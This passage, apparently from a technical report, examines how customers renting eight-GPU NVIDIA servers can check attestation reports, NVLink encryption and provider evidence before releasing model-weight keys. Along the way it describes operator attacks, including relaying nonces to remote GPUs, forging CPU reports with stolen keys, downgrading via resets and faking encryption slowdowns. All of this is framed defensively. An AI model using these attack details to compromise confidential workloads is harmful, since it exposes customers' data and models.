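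NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run with five results: preliminary checks and attestation for the GPUs, the same two for the switches, and the wiring check. The tool generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches. A remote customer needs the signed evidence, with a nonce they chose themselves, because an operator could fake the tool's printed "SUCCESS".

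NVIDIA's policy files for this mode are fixed, so a customer with stricter rules, such as a higher minimum firmware version, has to apply them separately. Other software can also handle these reports. For example, Google Cloud's attestation interface has a data type for eight Hopper GPUs and four switches.

### Eight Blackwell GPUs

The clearest public example for several Blackwell GPUs comes from Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service can check up to eight GPUs in one request. Its sample result is for B200-class GPUs with driver 590.48.01. It gives an overall pass or fail, followed by details for each GPU:

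- the chip model and a unique device number
- the driver and VBIOS versions
- whether the nonce, signatures and measurements are correct
- whether any certificate has expired or been revoked
- whether secure boot is on and debugging is off.

The sample has no entries for switches and omits the optional wiring fields. NVIDIA's *Attestation* page lists two requirements for switch attestation: an LS10 switch, which is the type in Hopper servers, and Protected PCIe mode. If Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs, which NVIDIA has not confirmed, the customer has less need to check the switches.

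Neither Intel's sample nor NVIDIA's list of GPU results has a field for NVLink encryption. The documented fields therefore do not fully support Asad and Grunseid's claim that a customer can verify "the whole arrangement", including encrypted NVLink, from the CPU and GPU reports.

One of the 64 measurement records might still cover NVLink encryption. Some records cover configuration as well as firmware, and a GPU in developer mode fails attestation, so the measurements seem to depend on at least some security settings. If turning off NVLink encryption changed a record, the comparison with the manifest could fail. NVIDIA would need to say which record changes, if any, and whether it also changes when only one of a GPU's links falls back to plaintext.

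The documentation may also be out of date. NVIDIA still describes one field as checking that the GPU is from the Ampere or Hopper generation, but Intel's Blackwell sample passes that check. NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* lists a separate example for several Blackwell GPUs. Customers should check whether the results from their own driver version include a field for NVLink encryption.

### Are the CPU and GPUs connected?

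TEE.fail exploits the fact that a GPU's report does not identify the VM using the GPU. This is the **binding problem**, and a nonce does not solve it because the nonce is not secret. The CPU and eight GPUs can all return valid reports containing the customer's nonce even if the operator sent it to eight GPUs in another building.

Combining the CPU and GPU results in one document does not prove that the CPU and GPUs are connected. Intel's service collects the CPU and GPU evidence independently. It checks the CPU report, sends the GPU reports to NVIDIA's verification service, and puts both results in one signed token. According to its documentation, the GPU can be in a local or remote server, so the token shows only that the evidence passed both checks.

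If the VM is genuine, using a distant GPU is not necessarily dangerous. The VM encrypts data with keys it agreed on with the GPU, so an operator between them sees only ciphertext. The operator can read the data if the VM is not really confidential, or if one device supplies the report while another receives the data. To prevent the second attack, the driver must check that the GPU that signed the report also holds the encryption keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not describe such a check.

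**Linking the reports in software** is one remedy. A CPU report has space for a short value chosen by software in the VM. The VM can first collect the GPU reports and then put this hash in the CPU report:

H(n, K, R₁, …, R₈)

Here n is the customer's nonce, K is a public key the VM has just created, and R₁ to R₈ are the GPU reports. The CPU's signature shows that the measured VM had these eight reports and chose this key. The customer can inspect the VM's software to see whether it sends data only to GPUs it has checked.

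*C8s* (2026) proposes a related approach for Kubernetes, a system that manages applications across many servers. Each server has a combined report that includes the GPU evidence, and a central service checks this evidence alongside the CPU measurement. An attacker can exploit reports that are independent of each other, so *CCxTrust* (2024) combines the CPU's report with one from a TPM, a security chip that records which software a machine has started. The same principle could apply to GPUs.

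This remedy depends on the CPU report being genuine. An attacker with a stolen CPU attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could put any hash in a forged report.

**Trusted I/O** would provide a stronger link once NVIDIA's driver supports it, because the security manager on the CPU side could attest to the connection to each GPU. It would still depend on an uncompromised CPU, and it would not cover the links between GPUs.

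### What a valid report leaves open

If the GPU checks pass, the customer has good evidence that each report came from a chip with a key that NVIDIA certified. The customer also knows which firmware version the chip loaded and that the firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values. *C8s* says the report also confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode. NVIDIA's list of results has no field named "confidential mode", so this confirmation probably depends on the measurement records.

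Matching hashes do not show that the firmware is free of flaws, since any flaw in NVIDIA's official release is also in the reference version. They also do not show that the encryption circuits work correctly. A GPU with the right firmware could still reuse a counter value because of a hardware mistake. A passive tap on a wire would also leave the firmware hashes unchanged. Checking for these problems requires other evidence, such as laboratory tests and audits.

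Attestation also describes the machine only at one moment. NVIDIA's post on Blackwell calls it "typically a one-time startup event". According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the GPU resets, so one check may be enough for an uninterrupted run. But a training job that lasts for weeks will probably restart after a failure. The customer should repeat the checks before sending the key again, and also if NVIDIA revokes a certificate or manifest during the run.

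### Reliance on NVIDIA and local verification

NVIDIA makes the GPUs, puts the secret keys in them, and signs their firmware. It also runs the certificate authority, publishes the reference manifests, and operates the revocation service. Someone who stole the right signing keys from NVIDIA could certify a fake GPU or approve malicious firmware, and the checks would still pass. The customer has no independent reference values to compare with NVIDIA's.

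Many customers also send their reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which does the comparison for them. Local verification replaces this service with software that the customer or another company runs. NVIDIA's tool for Protected PCIe mode can load evidence from a file, so a customer could collect the reports in the cloud and check them on their own premises.

With local verification, an error or intrusion at NVIDIA's verification service cannot produce a false pass. Local verification also reduces the effect of an outage there. When Intel's service relies on NVIDIA's and cannot reach it, Intel does not issue a token.

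But a local verifier still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data, according to Intel's documentation. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* describes an option to set the address from which the tool downloads manifests, which might let a customer keep local copies. The manifests' signatures would reveal any changes to those copies, but the customer would still need current revocation data to avoid accepting a manifest that NVIDIA had withdrawn.

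Another option accepts certificates that NVIDIA has put on hold. This can keep a service running, but a customer should first find out why NVIDIA put the certificate on hold.

"Local" can also mean inside the rented VM. In that case, the customer needs to verify the VM before trusting the result.

### Should a customer release the key?

Suppose a customer rents eight B200s to fine-tune a private model. The weights are encrypted, and the key is on a server in the customer's office. The customer built the VM's software, including a program that collects the GPU reports and adds the hash described above to the CPU report.

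The key server sends a new nonce and receives nine reports and the VM's public key. It then makes these checks in order:

| Check | False claim it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. The CPU report has a valid signature, its certificates are current, and the CPU firmware is recent enough | An ordinary VM is confidential |
| 2. The VM's measurement matches the customer's software | The operator's modified software is the customer's |
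| 3. The CPU report contains the expected hash of the nonce, public key and GPU reports | Old reports are new, or the operator's public key belongs to the VM |
| 4. All eight GPU reports have valid signatures and nonces, the expected chip model, and different device numbers | A fake or older GPU is a B200, or one GPU is eight |
| 5. NVIDIA has not revoked or suspended any GPU certificate or manifest | A withdrawn key or firmware version is still acceptable |
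| 6. The measurements match, secure boot is on, and debugging is off | Modified firmware is NVIDIA's official version |
| 7. The driver and VBIOS meet the customer's minimum versions | Outdated software supports the required protection |
| 8. The VM's software finds all eight GPUs in confidential mode, with NVLink working between them | A wrongly configured machine is ready for the job |

Check 2 needs care because the CPU measures only the software loaded when the VM starts. If the VM loads the GPU driver later from a disk, the measured software has to verify the driver first. Otherwise, an operator could replace the driver without changing the measurement.

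For check 7, driver 590 is a reasonable minimum, based on the customer's report in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption*. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of driver, VBIOS and confidential mode. A suitable version shows that encryption is possible but doesn't prove that it is on.

Check 8 relies on software in the VM, so it is only as trustworthy as checks 1 to 3. It can detect a mistake by the provider, but working NVLink connections are not evidence of encryption. If the driver reports the encryption status, the VM should check that too.

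If all eight checks pass, the key server can encrypt the model key with the VM's public key. The operator can copy the message but cannot decrypt it without the matching private key, which never leaves the VM.

A customer who mainly wants protection from the provider's host software could reasonably release the key if the provider confirms in writing that NVLink encryption is on with this exact driver and firmware. A customer who needs signed hardware evidence that every link is encrypted should withhold the key until NVIDIA identifies a measurement that covers this. If the customer fears that the operator will physically attack the server, even reports that pass every check are not enough, because the operator may have forged the CPU report on which the other checks depend.

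## What further evidence should a cloud provider show?

Laboratory tests, audits and the provider's records are needed to show that the encryption between the GPUs works and that nobody has tampered with the server, because attestation shows neither. Little of this evidence was public in late 2026. NVIDIA's white paper and its confidential computing page list no certificate that covers NVLink encryption, and no independent laboratory seems to have publicly reported capturing Blackwell's NVLink traffic and finding it unreadable.

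### Eight claims and the evidence for them

No standard appears to set out what a provider should show for encrypted GPU links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* has a related list for running models, with guarantees for service providers that include isolating the CPU and memory and attesting the running workload. The table below is a synthesis for multi-GPU training, based on the attacks and gaps from earlier sections.

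| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who can produce it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption is on for every link in the job | A signed measurement or driver setting for NVLink, the network encryption settings, and a link capture on the same type of server | Chip maker, provider, customer, laboratory | That the rented server behaves like the tested one |
| The operator never holds the keys | A design document that traces each key, and an outside review of the firmware and VM software | Chip maker, independent reviewer; the customer for network keys | That no undocumented way to extract a key exists |
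| The cryptography is implemented correctly | Algorithm tests, and a review of how the hardware handles counters and keys | Chip maker, accredited laboratory | That parts outside the tested module are sound |
| The receiver rejects altered, replayed or reordered packets | Fault injection on a live link | Laboratory | That it also rejects changes the laboratory did not try |
| No link falls back to plaintext after a reset, error or firmware update | Reset and downgrade tests, with a capture running | Laboratory; provider and customer in part | That rare errors and later firmware are safe |
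| Someone has measured side-channel leakage | Tests with a spy and a victim on the same hardware | Laboratory | That a better attack would not reveal more |
| The provider controls and logs physical access | An audit over several months, access logs, and inspections of the boards | Provider, auditor | That staff did not collude, and that the server arrived untampered |
| NVIDIA and the provider withdraw flawed firmware promptly | Dates for each past flaw, and a test with withdrawn firmware | Chip maker, provider, customer | That the current firmware has no unknown flaws |

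The provider should list the GPU model, the driver and firmware versions, the mode and the date with all of this evidence. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA usually ships the firmware for the GPU's control processor with the driver. A driver update can therefore change code inside the GPU, and test results for the old version may no longer apply.

### Settings and keys

NVIDIA's driver can report whether NVLink encryption is on. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, part of the driver's API documentation, lists three values for a system's multi-GPU mode: none, Protected PCIe and NVLE. NVLE stands for NVLink encryption, according to Asad and Grunseid. A program in the VM can read this value and start the job only if it is NVLE. It can also check that developer mode is off and that the driver reports a production environment rather than a simulated one.

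This setting partly makes up for the missing field in the attestation results, but it is weaker than a signed measurement because the customer has to trust the driver and the VM it runs in. It also has a single value for the whole system, and eight B200s have 144 NVLink connections to the switches (18 per GPU), so the setting might not change if one connection fell back to plaintext.

A provider may offer simpler evidence that proves less. For example, Google Cloud tells customers to check their GPU with a command that prints "CC status: ON". This output confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode but contains no information about NVLink.

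A customer should ask where the hardware creates and stores each key, and when it deletes the key. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys that protect VM and GPU memory are in slots that the hypervisor cannot access, and they are destroyed when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. NVIDIA has made no equally specific public statement about NVLink keys. Customers can produce their own evidence for the network between servers by running the key server themselves.

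An outside review of the PCIe encryption would also need to check how the counters work. Gu and colleagues found that several channels through the same copy engine share a key, but each channel has its own counter. A reviewer with the design documents could confirm that two channels never use the same IV and check whether NVLink uses a similar arrangement.

### Capturing traffic in a laboratory

The most direct test of NVLink encryption is to record the signals and look for known data. A laboratory with its own B200 server could proceed as follows:

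1. Turn encryption off, send a block of zeros from one GPU to another, and confirm that the recording decodes to zeros. Fast links scramble even plaintext to keep the signal balanced, so without this step a faulty decoder could look like working encryption.
2. Turn encryption on and send the zeros again. The recording should now look random.
3. Search the recording for repeated 16-byte blocks. When the data is all zeros, the ciphertext is just AES-GCM's random-looking stream, which never repeats a block under one key unless a counter value repeats.
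4. Record the same packets before and after they pass through a switch. If the encrypted data is identical, the switch only forwarded it. If it has changed, the switch probably decrypted and re-encrypted it, and the customer has to trust the switch.

A single repeat in step 3 would be strong evidence of a fault. One gigabyte contains 62.5 million blocks, and if they were random, the chance of any two of them matching would be less than one in 10²³. Restarting the link during the recording would also test for the counter reset described earlier.

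The laboratory would probably need NVIDIA's help to record and decode NVLink traffic.

A provider could also test for leaks without a probe on the wires by putting a distinctive sequence of bytes in the gradients, running a job across two servers, and searching shared memory and the network traffic for the sequence. This would catch training software that sends plaintext to the network card, which attestation misses. Finding the sequence would prove a leak, but its absence would be weaker evidence that there is none, because the software might have rounded or compressed the numbers before sending them.

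### Altering, replaying and reordering packets

A capture can show that the data is secret, but not that the receiver checks it for tampering. To test that, the laboratory also needs a device that changes packets in transit. The device should recompute the ordinary checksum after each change. Without a correct checksum, the link's normal error correction will discard the packet before the receiver checks the authentication tag.

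The laboratory would flip one bit of a packet, replay an old packet, swap two packets, and remove one. In each case, the receiving GPU should report an error or recover the correct data, and never write false data to memory. As a control, the laboratory should flip a bit with encryption off and confirm that the changed data arrives.

These tests cannot measure the length of the tag. Even with a 32-bit tag, the GPU would be expected to reject all of a million altered packets, because a random forgery gets past such a tag only once in about 4.3 billion attempts. But at the 3.5 billion packets per second assumed earlier for a B200, an attacker with unlimited attempts would succeed about every 1.2 seconds. The laboratory therefore also needs NVIDIA's design documents to find out how long the tag is and what the GPU does after a packet fails the check.

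### Resets and downgrades

An operator might be able to turn off the encryption by resetting the GPU, without having to break it. Gu and colleagues report that the confidential mode setting can be stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU, and that a change takes effect only at the next reset. An operator could therefore try to change the setting during a job and then cause a reset. A new attestation should detect this, but only if the customer's software requests one before it resumes training.

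NVIDIA's documentation already includes some useful tests. *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* covers a host reboot, a GPU reset, changed firmware, and expired or revoked attestation data. Attestation should fail if the evidence does not match. *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists tests that should fail, such as starting a modified VM image or using a GPU that is not in confidential mode.

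A provider could run these tests with a harmless key while the customer watches. For multi-GPU training, the customer should ask for three more:

- Start a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode, with its plaintext NVLink, and confirm that a key server that requires encrypted links refuses to release the key.
- Install an older driver or VBIOS that NVIDIA has not revoked, and confirm that the customer's minimum version blocks it.
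- Reset one GPU in the middle of a job, and confirm that the job stops until all eight GPUs have passed attestation again.

The GPU's ready state does not prove that anyone has repeated the checks. Google Cloud tells customers to set it with a command after each reboot. If a start-up script runs that command without first attesting the GPU, the job will resume on an unchecked machine. Clearing the state is more disruptive than setting it because, according to NVIDIA's operations guide, the driver then fails to load until the customer resets the whole VM.

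NVLink connections are harder to test because one may restart after an error without resetting the GPU or the VM, so none of the checks above would run. A laboratory could force restarts while recording the connection's traffic. If it saw no plaintext in 1,000 restarts, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of restarts under those conditions would expose plaintext. An attacker would look for conditions the laboratory had not tried, so a reviewer should also read the firmware that restarts the connection.

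By default, a GPU has to reset when it moves from one NVLink partition to another, according to NVIDIA's notes for driver 580. The alternative, trusted partition mode, lets GPUs move between partitions, apparently without that reset. A provider that uses trusted mode to divide a rack between customers should also show, with a test, that the previous customer's keys and data do not survive the move.

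### What a customer can measure

A customer can check the encryption on PCIe well from inside the VM, because the CPU does part of the work in software. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB of data from a GPU to the VM and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, which handled 8.44 GiB in total. This is good evidence that the data went through decryption, provided the VM itself is genuine.

The same method does not work for NVLink, where the GPU's hardware does all the encryption and the customer's software handles only plaintext. The customer can still measure speed and delay, but confidential mode makes this awkward. Asad and Grunseid warn that CUDA's usual timers can return negative values and that the profiling tools turn off their GPU tracing, so they used the GPU's global clock or measured total running time instead. On Hopper, NVIDIA expects its standard sample program for measuring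 bandwidth between GPUs to fail in Protected PCIe mode, so a customer would need another tool, such as NCCL's test programs.

Speed tests are good for finding configuration mistakes. If GPUs that should exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second exchange only 10, their traffic is probably going through the CPU instead of over NVLink. Repeating the test after each restart can also reveal changes.

A slowdown typical of encryption is much weaker evidence. In Verma and Drean's tests, confidential mode also slowed GPUs whose NVLink traffic was in plaintext, so a customer who sees a slowdown cannot tell whether NVLink encryption contributed to it.

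A customer learns little about whether encryption is on from seeing the expected slowdown, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the customer is already 80% sure that encryption is on, and that the slowdown would appear 90% of the time with encryption and 60% of the time without it, because the other protections can also cause it. Seeing the slowdown would then raise the customer's confidence only to about 86%.

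This assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the customer. A dishonest operator could imitate the slowdown. Turning off two of a GPU's 18 NVLink connections would reduce its bandwidth by 11%, about the same as the loss Asad and Grunseid measured for copy-engine transfers. A genuine driver should report the missing connections, but an operator who has faked the VM's attestation could replace the driver too. The operator could also slow the customer's data by sending extra traffic through the switches.

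### Side channels, physical access and revocation

A laboratory could measure side-channel leakage on Blackwell by repeating the experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran on older GPUs. It would put two customers' VMs on one board, run different training jobs in one, and see how often a spy in the other could identify the job. It should report results with the performance counters off and with encryption both on and off.

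A provider can avoid much of this problem by never sharing a board. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its confidential container software, requires the provider to assign all the GPUs on a host to one confidential VM. A provider that follows this rule can show its configuration as evidence.

The provider should show who can enter the server room, who can open a server, and how it would know if someone had done either. Useful records include door logs, video, numbered seals on the case, and photographs of the boards on arrival and after each repair. The operator keeps these records, so they are of limited use for detecting tampering by the operator itself. An outside auditor can compare them with staff rotas and repair tickets, and inspect a few servers chosen at random.

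Prompt revocation depends on both NVIDIA and the provider. For each past serious flaw, a customer could ask when NVIDIA learned of it, released a fix, and revoked the old firmware, and when the provider finished updating its servers. Even if the fix is released quickly, the old firmware is still accepted until it is revoked. The provider may not know all these dates, so the customer may have to ask NVIDIA.

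### What the main certificates cover

Four schemes often appear in security documents for cloud services. They examine very different things.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who does the work | What it could show about NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | A defined cryptographic module: its algorithms, key handling, self-tests and, at higher levels, resistance to tampering | An accredited laboratory; the US and Canadian governments issue the certificate | That the encryption hardware implements AES-GCM correctly and manages its keys properly |
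| Common Criteria | Whether a product meets the security claims in a document called the security target | A licensed laboratory; a national authority issues the certificate | Whatever the security target claims about NVLink, which may be nothing |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | The firmware of data-centre devices, usually including its source code | A review company approved by the Open Compute Project, an industry group | That reviewers examined the firmware that sets up the links |
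| SOC 2 | A service company's controls, such as staff access, monitoring and change management | An independent accounting firm | That the provider controlled access to its servers |

**FIPS 140-3** is the most relevant to the cryptography. Laboratories test the algorithms by giving the module known inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct answers. They also check how a module that uses AES-GCM avoids repeating an IV. But the certificate applies only to the named module and version, running in an approved mode. It does not show that a cloud provider has turned the module on, or that all the traffic passes through it.

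A provider could therefore describe its service as using "FIPS-validated encryption" even if the validation does not cover NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that the VM's side of the PCIe encryption runs in the widely used OpenSSL library, and some versions of OpenSSL's cryptographic module have certificates. Such a certificate would not cover the GPU's encryption circuits. A customer should ask for the certificate number and read its public security policy, which defines the module's boundary. The older FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list in September 2026, so a new offer should cite FIPS 140-3.

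A **Common Criteria** certificate also covers only what is in the security target, so a vendor can leave a feature out and still receive a certificate for the rest of the product. The quickest check is to search the security target for "NVLink".

**OCP S.A.F.E.** works well with attestation. The review company publishes a short report that includes a hash of the firmware it examined. If the GPU's signed report contains the same hash, the customer knows that the server is running the reviewed version. The review covers firmware, so it could miss a mistake in the encryption circuits.

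A **SOC 2** Type 1 report describes the design of the controls on one date, while for a Type 2 report auditors test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Only Type 2 gives useful evidence about physical access. The customer should check that the report covers the building that houses the GPUs. Auditors do not normally test encryption hardware for a SOC 2 report, so even a perfect one would provide almost no evidence about NVLink.

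NVIDIA's white paper excludes certification details from its scope, so a certificate may still exist. NVIDIA may also have unpublished test results. Until NVIDIA or a laboratory names a certificate or report that covers NVLink encryption, customers should assume that none exists. NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself" and advises them to have their full set-up reviewed.

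### What providers offer and publish

The largest cloud companies' first confidential GPU services gave each VM a single GPU, so there was no NVLink traffic to protect. The clearest claims about encrypted NVLink come from smaller companies.

| Provider | Confidential GPU offer | Public evidence about links between GPUs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | NCCads H100 v5 machines, introduced in 2024, with one H100 and an AMD confidential VM | None needed for one GPU | A multi-GPU machine with encrypted NVLink is unconfirmed |
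| Google Cloud | A3 machine with one H100 and an Intel confidential VM | Commands to check the GPU's mode; an attestation format for eight Hopper GPUs and four switches | The format does not show that Google rents out such a machine, and Hopper would leave NVLink in plaintext |
| AWS | Trainium machines connected by NeuronLink | No confirmed encryption of NeuronLink | AWS designs the chips and runs the service |
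| Corvex | B200 servers with encrypted NVLink, announced in March 2026 | A press release that calls the deployment verified | No published test results |
| Tinfoil | AI models running in confidential VMs | Speed tests on eight B300s and eight H200s | No capture of the traffic |
| Phala | Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs | Speed tests on B300s | No comparison with NVLink encryption off, and no capture |

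The speed tests are useful evidence that confidential mode works with several GPUs and is fast enough to use. They are not security tests.

None of the six has published evidence for all eight claims. Large companies such as Microsoft and Google have long-established audits of their buildings and staff, so they can probably support the claim about physical access better than a small company. A small company that rents space in a data centre may need to show the data centre owner's audit as well as its own. A customer who wants encrypted NVLink may therefore have to choose between a provider with stronger audits and one with the right hardware mode.

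### How much can a provider keep secret?

Providers have good reasons to withhold some of this evidence. Camera positions and guard schedules would help a burglar, and details of an unfixed flaw would help any attacker. A provider may also have signed an agreement with NVIDIA not to disclose the design of NVIDIA's hardware, since NVIDIA's competitors would like to know how NVLink works.

These reasons are weaker for the encryption design. Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the keys, because designs leak and keys are easier to replace. PCIe's link encryption follows a published standard, so publishing the design of an encrypted link is practical. Gu and colleagues argue that NVIDIA's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether its protection meets the requirements of confidential computing.

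Where secrecy is justified, an auditor can examine the evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. The industry already does this. Google engineers reviewed the source code of Intel's TDX before it was widely available, and in 2023 the companies published the flaws they found. Many providers also show their SOC 2 reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

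A confidential audit requires the customer to trust the auditor, even though the chip maker or provider usually pays for the work and may decide what the auditor can see. The public summary should therefore name the auditor and list the exact hardware and firmware versions, the tests, any failures that remain unfixed, and what was outside the scope. A claim such as "an independent firm has verified our encryption" leaves out all of these details.

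Providers need not each pay for such an audit. All HGX B200 servers use the same GPUs and switch chips, so NVIDIA could pay for one laboratory test of NVLink encryption for each major firmware version. Every provider could then cite the result and add its own evidence about configuration, keys and physical access.
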